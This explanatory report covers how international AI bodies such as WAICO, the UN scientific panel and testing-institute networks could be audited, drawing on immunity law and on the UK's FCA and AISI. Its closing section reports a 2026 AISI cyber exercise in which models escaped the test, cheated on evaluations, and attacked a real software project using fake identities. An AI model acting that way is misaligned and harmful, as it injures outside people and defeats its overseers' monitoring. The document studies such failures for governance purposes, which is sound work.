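# How international bodies that oversee AI can govern and audit their own risks

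## What an international body is and how an organisation checks its own risks

An international AI body is an organisation that several states set up with a remit over artificial intelligence (AI). It may study the technology, test systems, inspect the companies that make them, set rules or build AI of its own. Any of this work can harm people outside the organisation. An inspector can leak a company's secrets. An evaluator can clear a dangerous system by mistake, or soften its findings because a powerful member state pressures it. A laboratory can lose control of its own experiment.

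When a private company does such things, a national regulator can search its offices, fine it or close it, and the people it harmed can sue. No national regulator has full authority over an international organisation, so most checks on one must come from its own structure or from agreements it has made with others.

### How states create an organisation

Lawyers have no agreed definition of an international organisation, though they largely agree on its typical features. Reinisch (2023) collected these in *First report on the settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*, written for the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body on international law. The members, mostly states, create the organisation under international law, give it a common and usually public task, and set up organs that can express a will of its own. Two states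 are enough to form one. A company or charity, by contrast, is created under a country's national law and stays subject to it, even if it works in many countries.

Governments usually create an international organisation by treaty. They negotiate the text, sign it and ratify it at home, and the treaty takes effect once an agreed number have ratified it. The treaty sets the organisation's purpose, powers, voting rules and funding. It normally also gives the organisation legal personality, meaning that the organisation can sign treaties itself, claim immunity and bear responsibility for its own wrongs.

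International organisations tend to have the same four organs, though the names differ. Every member state has a seat in the members' assembly, which meets once a year or less often and typically adopts the budget, admits new members and elects the board. The board is a smaller group, usually of member states' representatives, that supervises the organisation between assembly meetings. The executive head (a director-general, president or executive director) runs the organisation day to day and leads the secretariat, its permanent staff.

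Secretariat staff are supposed to serve only the organisation. United Nations staff, for example, may not take instructions from any government. Most board members, however, represent governments. The board members supervising an international AI body would therefore represent states that pay for its work and have a stake in its findings, and some of those states would be home to the companies it tests.

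### Immunity, and what it blocks

Immunity is the legal protection that keeps national courts and authorities from acting against an international organisation. The main argument for it is equality among the members. If judges in the country that hosts its headquarters could order the organisation to hand over files or call off an inspection, that country would have a power over it that the other members lack.

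Immunity protects an international organisation from more than lawsuits. Under the United Nations' 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities, the organisation's premises are inviolable and its property is immune from search and confiscation, and many other organisations have similar terms. Even if a national safety authority has rules for every laboratory in the country, it cannot enter an immune one without consent or back up a refused licence with a fine or closure order. If someone copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from an international body's servers, the host country's police could not seize the servers unless the body agreed. An organisation can waive its immunity. It can also agree with its host country to follow local safety law, and the terms of that agreement then determine what the host can enforce.

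The extent of an international body's immunity from lawsuits also depends on wording, and the leading American case was about a single phrase. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), a sister organisation of the World Bank with 184 member states at the time, lent money for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, on condition that the operator met certain environmental standards. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based, alleging that it had paid out the money without making sure that the operator complied, and that the plant had damaged their surroundings and livelihoods. A US statute of 1945 gives international organisations "the same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. That immunity was almost total in 1945, but foreign governments have since lost it for commercial acts, first through a change of US policy in 1952 and then through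 a statute of 1976. The judges had to decide whether "the same" referred to the immunity foreign governments had in 1945 or the immunity they have today.

In February 2019 the Supreme Court chose today's rule by seven votes to one. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, Perkins and Pei (2019) called the decision a "sea change". Their law firm had defended a development bank in the older case that the Court overruled. The IFC had warned of a flood of litigation and of judges second-guessing its decisions. The majority thought these fears "inflated", because an organisation's charter can grant it more immunity than the statute does, some development lending may not count as commercial, and a suit needs a real connection to the United States. Justice Breyer, the lone dissenter, replied that organisations would now be uncertain whether their core work was commercial.

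The villagers still lost in July 2021, when the appeals court ruled in D.C. Circuit's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that the core of their complaint was the plant's operation in India. The court held that without that operation, a loan decision in Washington would not have been wrongful. It also rejected the argument that the IFC had waived its immunity. On 25 April 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2022).

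The ruling exposes an AI body to lawsuits only in limited circumstances. It binds only American courts, and because it concerns lawsuits, it gives no agency a right to search or license anything. It also does not affect organisations with stronger immunity clauses of their own, including the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund, according to projectfinance.law's *Development banks*. The founders of an AI body could copy such a clause, although Perkins and Pei caution that an American court may not apply a treaty's wording unless Congress has passed a law to implement it. Without an enforceable clause, a body that sold testing services to companies in California and leaked their secrets there might have to defend itself in court if the claimants persuaded a judge that the testing was commercial.

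Organisations are not supposed to use immunity to escape every claim. The International Law Commission adopted draft guidelines on this point at first reading on 29 May 2026 (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, explained that states are to respect immunity and that organisations, in return, are to provide another way of settling disputes with private parties. Replies to a questionnaire had shown that organisations mainly use two methods. Administrative or staff tribunals hear employees' complaints about matters such as dismissal. In arbitration, the organisation and another party, such as a supplier, agree to accept the decision of a private panel.

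People who have neither a job nor a contract with the organisation, like the villagers in Gujarat, are in the weakest position. The draft guidelines cover them, but the guidelines are recommendations, and Fife explained that the duty to provide for settlement is one of conduct, not of result. All these remedies also come after the harm, and only people who know about it can use them. A company whose secrets leaked from an AI body might never find out. Prevention therefore falls to people inside the organisation.

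### Three lines around one dangerous test

Most large organisations divide that preventive work according to the three lines model. Operating staff manage the risks of what they do, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks both. The usual reference is a paper by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), the profession's international association, which reworked an older scheme called the "three lines of defense". The IIA (2026) replaced that paper in July. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the revision keeps the core structure and has more on independence and coordination.

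Suppose an international AI body wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. To find out, its testers must switch off the model's safeguards and ask it how to make one. Some of the answers may be hazardous, and the model without safeguards is also a hazard because a thief could copy it.

Before any testing begins, the board sets the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it will accept. For example, it might accept tests that overrun or produce nothing, but rule out any test in which an unlocked model can reach the internet. Without such a statement, officials who later disagree about safety have only their own opinions to go on.

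The testing team is the first line. It runs the test and owns the risk. Its leader writes the plan, picks isolated computers, limits who may read the answers and decides when to stop. The leader reports through the ordinary chain of managers to the executive head.

The risk function, led by the chief risk officer, is the second line. Its staff assess and challenge risk-taking but do not run the activities they assess. They read the test plan and ask, for example, whether anyone has tried to break the isolation, how many copies of the model exist and who deletes them. They may also help the testers write a better plan. If the two sides cannot agree, the chief risk officer takes her objection to the executive head and, where the rules give her direct access, to the risk committee, the committee of the board that reviews the main risks and how much of each is acceptable. The IIA describes the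 second line as providing "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", which does not include a veto, so an organisation that wants its chief risk officer to be able to halt a test has to write that power into its rules.

Internal audit, the third line, consists of employees who check whether controls work. After the team's test, they compare the plan with the computer logs to see whether the team used the machines it had promised and met the risk function's conditions. They also check how closely the risk function read the plan. They report their findings to the executive head and to the board, generally through the audit committee. That committee, often made up of outside experts, oversees internal and external audit and advises or reports to the board.

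The last check is the external auditor, often a member state's national audit office, which examines the accounts and sometimes performance. It might discover that the organisation paid for secure computers that never arrived. Accountants would find it harder to judge whether the computers were isolated well enough, and they may have no mandate to consider it.

The IIA states explicitly that all the roles operate at the same time, even though the lines are numbered. Internal audit can therefore examine the body's rules for dangerous tests without waiting for an accident, even when nobody is running such a test.

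### Who can dismiss the checkers

An organisation can fill all these posts and still have no real check. Whether the check works depends on who hires the checkers, who can dismiss them and who sets their budget. An auditor who needs the executive head's goodwill to keep her job can work out, without being threatened, which findings would be unwelcome, and put off auditing those areas for another year. A limited budget can weaken the check even less visibly. An audit office with two accountants and no one who understands machine learning will honestly report that it found no fault with the virus test, because its staff don't know enough to find one.

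The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) gives the board power over internal audit. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets the audit head without management present. The organisation's executive head may handle administrative matters such as leave and office space.

| Role | Reports to | Who controls the post and the budget |
|---|---|---|
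| Testing team | Executive head, through its managers | Executive head |
| Risk function, under the chief risk officer | Executive head, and the risk committee where the rules allow | The organisation chooses; a board vote on appointment and dismissal protects the post best |
| Internal audit | Board, through the audit committee | Board |
| External auditor | Board and members' assembly | Usually the members' assembly or the board |

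The IIA regards the risk function as "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines, because its staff take part in management's decisions. Reporting directly to the board gives it some independence, and the law requires this in some industries, notably banking. No such law binds an international organisation, so its founders must put the requirement in the treaty or its board must adopt it as a rule.

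Small organisations are also tempted to save a salary by asking the head of internal audit to manage risk, which would leave her auditing her own decisions. The 2026 revision calls for safeguards in such cases, according to IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* (2026). The earlier paper had already concluded that someone else must provide assurance on the areas she manages.

In an international body, board control protects the checkers from the executive head but not from the board itself. If the largest contributor wants the virus test done quickly, or wants a model from one of its own country's companies to pass, its representative can use its vote on the auditor's budget to apply pressure. Outside experts on the audit committee reduce that pressure, provided that no single government can pick or remove them.

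### How the model reached AI

The model became well known through banking. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, writes that its origins are obscure, but that a British financial regulator was among the first to name it in print, in 2003. Its popularity grew sharply after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, as supervisors looked for better ways to control risk-taking. By 2015, three-quarters of the internal auditors in a worldwide survey who had heard of the model said their organisations followed it.

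*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) was an early attempt to apply the three lines model to AI in detail. Schuett proposed that research and product leads at AI companies form the first line, that a chief risk officer head the second and report to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board, and that internal audit serve as the third. Based on public information, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories of the time seemed to have adopted the model, though the big companies did have internal auditors. The article does not cover governments.

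Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence he did find concerned only internal audit. In one survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions of risk. Critics he cites argue that risk staff grow close to the people they are meant to challenge, or lack the skill to challenge them, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. They also warn that when several people share responsibility, it can happen that nobody takes it. The lack of skill is a particular problem in AI testing, because the few people who understand a new AI model well are likely to be the ones running the test.

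Discussion of international institutions followed within months. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a group drawn from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sketched four types:

- a commission to build scientific consensus, on the pattern of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC;
- a governance organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, with the aviation and nuclear agencies as precedents;
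- a public-private partnership to spread access to advanced AI, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for vaccines;
- a joint safety research project, comparable to the physics laboratory CERN.

These institutions would carry different risks. A commission's main risk is a wrong or politicised finding, whereas a monitoring agency would hold companies' secrets and a research project would run hazardous tests. The key challenges Ho and colleagues listed include politicisation, the pace of AI progress and access to models, but not oversight of the institutions themselves. It was reasonable to leave that for later in 2023, when the institutions were hypothetical. States have since set up bodies that do some of these jobs.

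A bank that adopts the three lines is also overseen by a supervisor. Arndorfer and Minto, two of the critics in Schuett's survey, proposed in 2015 to count supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line. National regulators answer to courts and a parliament. An international AI body has no regulator above it, only its external auditor, its member states and whatever outside scrutiny it has agreed to accept. Other international organisations have managed inspectors, laboratories and large sums of money under the same conditions for decades, and their record is the best evidence on who can check an AI body.

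## The international AI bodies that exist in 2026

The international AI bodies are too new to have a track record. Governments launched a network of their testing institutes in November 2024. The UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel in February 2026, and the members of a new organisation based in Shanghai first met in November 2026. So far, outsiders can judge these bodies only by their founding terms and powers. Only the Shanghai organisation has its own treaty. The panel is part of the United Nations, and the network is an arrangement among national offices.

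### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. None of the 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Eight more governments, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them all). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*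 (2026). That month, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and Yicai reported that China was the first country to do so. The Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. It is less clear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the day the agreement takes effect and the day of the Russian government's decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

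Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, Klerk.ru reports. Official accounts of it deal mainly with the organisation's purposes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) says the agreement covers functions, structure, decision-making and membership, but does not give the rules. None of these accounts explains who sits on the board, how members vote, who appoints the executive head or who funds the organisation. Xinhua's list of subjects also omits funding, audit and conflicts of interest, although the list is not exhaustive.

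Xinhua reports that members will act on the principle of sovereign equality, which may or may not mean one vote for each country. The members of the World Bank are also sovereign equals, but their votes depend mostly on their shareholdings.

China would have a strong position in WAICO under almost any voting rule because it proposed the organisation, hosts it, ratified the agreement first and is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's official records. If China also turns out to be the largest contributor, having an external auditor from another country will matter more than in an organisation whose host and main funder are different states.

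WAICO's members met for the first time in Beijing in November. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official claimed that some other members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The department would study how people develop and use AI, so it would not oversee WAICO's own risks.

As officials describe them, WAICO's tasks involve little that is dangerous, and they don't include inspecting companies or testing dangerous models. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Xinhua lists training and joint research for developing countries first, then a platform to match countries that need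 AI with countries that can supply it. It also reports that membership will not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development.

The matching platform could still do commercial harm. Suppose a health ministry with few engineers asks WAICO which diagnostic system to buy, and the adviser who answers is on loan from a company that sells one. The ministry may be tied to a poor system for years, and rival companies will never learn why they lost. Technical standards create the same risk, because a standard can favor one supplier's product. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any official authority. If so, WAICO needs rules on conflicts of interest before it gives its first advice.

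### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set the terms of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a resolution of 26 August 2025 (Russian edition, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, lead the work.

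The Panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a late draft, limited the Panel's work to non-military AI.

Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might conflict with their role. But an expert who advises an AI company can disclose this and still draft the passage about that company's kind of system, unless the co-chairs step in. Because so few people are experts in the newest models, a ban on industry ties would exclude some of the Panel's best-informed members. The Panel could instead keep members from drafting or voting on passages that involve their own interests.

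Governments do not approve the Panel's findings line by line. They hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year in the General Assembly and can complain there. The UN's auditors can examine what the secretariat spends on the Panel, but they are not qualified to judge its scientific findings. Catching mistakes in those findings is therefore left to the Panel's members and any outside scientists they consult.

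Keeping governments from approving the text has a clear advantage, because they can't remove material from it. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, lets governments approve its summaries sentence by sentence. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income group from one summary, though the figures stayed in the full report. Some of the scientists involved later protested in the journal *Science*. A government with no vote on the text can still press its own nationals on the UN's AI panel, object to appointments or refuse to fund the work. The United States strongly objected in February 2026 when the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve the AI panel's 40 members, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

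Political pressure on an AI panel would also be harder to detect than pressure on a climate panel, because AI risk has no settled method of measurement. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on best current practice. Engineers who estimate the risk of a reactor accident list the ways the plant can fail and assign a probability to each. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, so nobody can list every way it might fail. Most research on catastrophic AI risk is therefore qualitative, and authors often convey uncertainty through narrative instead of explicit probabilities. If panel members softened a sentence to please a government, outsiders could not expose the change by redoing a calculation. Publishing reviewers' comments and members' dissents would give outsiders something to check.

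The Panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. The summary in the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) promises a balanced analysis, meaning one that weighs the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. The Panel also warned that governments may get the evidence they need for regulating AI too late to act on it, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported from Geneva in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. The Panel's most serious risk, which no financial audit would reveal, is that its own reports could delay regulation. Forty people who must agree on a text can easily produce a late or bland one, and a government that reads it as reassurance may put off rules it needs.

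### Testing institutes and testing standards

The network of government testing institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) credits the United States with promoting its creation and describes joint testing of the most advanced models as part of the cooperation. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

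The network is a forum with no treaty, no immunity and no board in the sense used here. Each institute gets its budget and orders from its own government, and a company whose secrets leak from an institute can turn to that country's courts, parliament and auditors. This makes the network easier to hold to account than an international organisation.

Joint tests weaken that advantage. In the network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how their different methods affected the results. Anyone could already download that model, so a leak would have done Meta little harm. If three institutes shared an unreleased model, however, each country's auditors could check only how their own institute handled it. A written agreement could fix this by making one institute responsible for each copy of the model and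 letting the partners see that institute's security records. The institutes would also need a rule for publishing results when they disagree, since a government might otherwise hold back a result that embarrassed one of its companies.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that long predates AI governance, is moving into testing. In March 2025 it adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products, and the standard's backers are turning it into a shared testing system. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the work, Stokel-Walker reports. He points out that whoever writes a benchmark decides what counts as safe. A badly chosen test could falsely reassure many countries at once, especially those without their own institute to check the result.

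At its July 2026 summit, the ITU also helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Its job is to widen access to AI and build trust, and it cannot make rules. Signatories of an open letter objected that it had no members from civil society or universities. The commission therefore lacks the people most likely to criticise the products its corporate members sell.

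### Calls for a stronger institution

Several leaders want a body with more power than any of these. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for an international institution that would set standards, help with verification and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. The appeal also calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, as well as independent audits, and on governments to set up joint reporting of serious incidents. Anews names no other government that signed or refused. It describes audits only of companies and reports nothing about who would audit the institution.

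In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, and argued that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)).

The American position makes that timetable doubtful. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly, and the two governments announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, The Business Times reports. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, a UN agency, said in July that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach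 in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker. An inspection agency without the United States would have no right to enter the laboratories of many of the leading companies. It could still inspect elsewhere and publish findings, so it would have many of the risks of a full agency while achieving less.

### How much control each body needs now

| Body | Most serious harm it could do with its present powers | Checks it needs now |
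|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Biased advice or standards that favour one country's suppliers | Conflict-of-interest rules, an external auditor from outside the host country, published voting rules |
| UN Scientific Panel | A late, bland or politically softened finding | Recusal as well as disclosure, outside scientific review, published dissents |
| Network of testing institutes | A leak or a suppressed result in a joint test | A written agreement for each joint test, on top of national controls |
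| ITU's work on AI testing | False assurance from a poor benchmark | Independent trials of the benchmark, disclosure of who wrote and funded it |

None of these bodies needs the full three lines today. A chief risk officer for the scientific panel would have almost nothing to do, since its members review existing research and do not run tests. Spending the money on outside reviewers would do more good.

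WAICO seems to do little so far that could hurt anyone, and its small secretariat cannot spare many people to check their colleagues' work, so its founders could reasonably wait to add controls until it does more. But by then some members would already benefit from WAICO's contracts and posts, and the members would have to agree to the controls. Any change that needed a treaty amendment would also have to go back to national governments.

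The members could instead agree now on what will trigger each control. An external auditor would start work with the first budget. WAICO would need a risk function and security audits before it accepted its first confidential model or trade secret. Before its first hazardous test, it would need hold points, stages that work may not pass until a named authority gives written consent. These promises would require almost nothing of members today, and a government that refused to make them would have to explain why.

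The institution that Norway and Finland propose could not phase in its controls this way. Verification can involve handling companies' secrets from the first inspection, so the institution would need security, auditors and rules for dismissing its head in place before it opened.

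## A national comparison: how British regulators are checked

An international inspection agency would have to build its own controls before it opened, whereas a new national authority is already subject to many such controls through the courts, parliament and state auditor. Two British bodies are useful comparisons. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the government but has no regulatory powers. Both have made serious mistakes, so we can see which checks worked and which came too late.

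### Inside the Financial Conduct Authority

Parliament created the FCA through a 2012 Act, and it opened in April 2013. It is legally a company. The firms it regulates fund it through a levy, and ministers do not direct its daily work, so it resembles an international organisation more closely than most public bodies do.

The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, appoints the chair, the chief executive and most other board members of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It appoints two members jointly with the business secretary, and a deputy governor of the Bank of England is automatically a member. Most members must be non-executives, who supervise the organisation without working in it. The Treasury can dismiss its appointees only for incapacity, serious misconduct or a serious conflict of interest, but it can choose not to renew their contracts. The chancellor, George Osborne, did this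 in July 2015 to the FCA's first chief executive, Martin Wheatley, who left that September.

Non-executive members run both the FCA's audit committee and its risk committee. Below the board, the FCA uses the three lines model. The staff who authorise and supervise firms are the first line, the Risk and Compliance Oversight division is the second, and internal audit, which reports to the audit committee, is the third.

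### The checks from outside

The Treasury has the strongest check on the FCA. When it suspects that a regulatory failure has harmed the public, it can set up an inquiry itself or order the FCA to commission one. Parliament acts mainly through the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which questions the FCA's leaders in public.

The head of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, examines the accounts of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and can also review its performance. In 2022, for example, the NAO investigated how the FCA had responded when steelworkers received bad advice to leave their pension scheme. The FCA cannot choose a different auditor. Ministers cannot dismiss the head of the NAO, because that takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

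People and firms with a direct interest can ask the High Court to strike down an unlawful FCA decision (judicial review). Firms that the FCA penalises can also take their case to a specialist tribunal, which looks at the evidence afresh. Both routes suit people who object to something the FCA did, but offer little to those who lost money because it did nothing.

That person cannot usually sue for damages either. By statute, the FCA owes no damages for what it does or fails to do in carrying out its functions, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. The usual justification is that a regulator that feared lawsuits would hesitate to act against rich firms. This protection is much narrower than an international organisation's immunity, because judges can still overturn the FCA's decisions and police with a warrant can search its offices.

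The last check is the complaints scheme. Someone unhappy with the FCA's own answer to a complaint can go to an independent complaints commissioner, whom the Treasury now appoints. The commissioner can recommend an apology or a payment. The FCA may refuse, but the commissioner can make it publish its response.

### London Capital & Finance

Nearly all of this existed when London Capital & Finance (LCF) collapsed in January 2019. LCF sold the public mini-bonds, which are loans to a company that the lender cannot easily sell on, and promised interest of up to 8% a year. It passed most of the money to a small group of connected companies. About 11,600 people had invested roughly £237 million, an average of about £20,000 each. In 2024 a High Court judge found that LCF had been a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

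Selling these bonds was mostly not a regulated activity. In June 2016 the FCA authorised LCF to do other financial work, though LCF seems to have done little or none of it. LCF could then advertise itself as FCA-authorised, and most of the money came in after that.

In May 2019 the Treasury used its power to order an independent investigation, which the FCA's own board had also called for. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired Court of Appeal judge, led it. The FCA formally appointed her, with the Treasury's approval, and she depended on the FCA for documents, some of which came late. The *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* appeared in December 2020, almost two years after the collapse.

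Gloster found that the FCA had not regulated LCF effectively, and that its policies and habits were more to blame than any one decision. A financial adviser had written to warn the FCA about LCF in 2015, before it authorised the firm. Members of the public later rang the FCA's contact centre to report suspicions, including of fraud. Staff often went no further once they saw that the bonds fell outside regulation, and some wrongly reassured callers about LCF's status. LCF also broke the advertising rules several times. Each time, staff had it correct the advertisement and closed the file, and nobody asked why it kept breaking the rules. Many of the people handling LCF had no training in reading a company's accounts for signs of fraud.

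The committees and the second and third lines could do little with information that did not reach them, such as a warning that a call handler had set aside. An international testing body would have the same weakness. An engineer at an AI company might write to say that her employer gave the testers a tamer version of its model than the one it plans to sell. Someone junior will open that letter, and unless a rule sends it to people outside the testing team, it may end up with the team whose result she is disputing.

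Gloster also held Andrew Bailey, chief executive from 2016 to 2020, and two other senior executives responsible for failures in the areas they ran. Bailey had become governor of the Bank of England by the time she finished. He had objected to these passages while she was drafting, but she kept them in. In February 2021 the Treasury Committee questioned both of them in public. Bailey apologised to the bondholders, but argued that he had inherited a weak organisation and had been reforming it. Gloster accepted that reforms were under way but thought them too slow to help with LCF.

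Dismissal was no use against a man who had already moved to a bigger job. The public questioning still mattered, but it is hard to copy internationally. A national parliament can invite the former head of an international organisation to explain a failure, but former heads keep their immunity for official acts and can decline to attend.

The FCA accepted all nine of Gloster's recommendations to it, and the Treasury accepted the four addressed to ministers. The FCA had already banned the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors in January 2020, and it made the ban permanent a year later. It also promised better training and a better system for passing on information from callers.

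The bondholders had no right to compensation from the FCA. An industry-funded compensation scheme covered a minority of them. For most of the others, the Treasury offered 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000 each, at an expected cost of about £120 million, and Parliament passed an Act in 2021 to allow the payments. Ministers insisted that the case was exceptional. Savers were compensated because MPs had constituents who had lost money, and no assembly of foreign governments faces the same public pressure.

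### The AI Security Institute

AISI is part of a government department and lacks the FCA's powers and separate legal existence. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Under voluntary agreements, companies let AISI test their models before release (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding (The Indian Express, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*).

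In late July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven AI models. In ten of those runs, a model went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, tried to place malicious code in a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

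AISI was responsible for the test conditions. Its testers had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, which it could do as a trusted partner. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI admitted that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reassessed it quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the model treated the task as impossible to finish within its limits.

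On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. A risk function that read the finding would have had good reason to ask whether the next exercise needed an open internet connection, even though cheating in a test is very different from deceiving strangers. As at the FCA, people inside the organisation knew something relevant, and those deciding how to run the work did not act on it in time.

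That same week, on 22 July, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed AISI, and announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026)). AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. One minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke for AISI throughout, so the move did not leave the incident without a responsible minister.

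AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI's minister, Narayan, told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly". Staff did act quickly after the alert, but the models had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. AISI was more critical of itself than Narayan was. It explained that general monitoring had picked up the traffic after the fact, and that it had no system designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

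AISI investigated first. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, with a longer technical report. By then it had told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with the company to remove what the models had left behind and notify the users the models had contacted.

Two further investigations appeared on 23 October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examined the model's behaviour rather than AISI's own security. AISI's researchers replayed versions of the exercise, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The paper also found similar results in other companies' models.

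Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events from the developer's side. Anthropic staff restarted the exercise from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). This is evidence that AISI's settings were only part of the cause. Anthropic also said that its usual safeguards, which AISI had switched off, would have flagged the behaviour.

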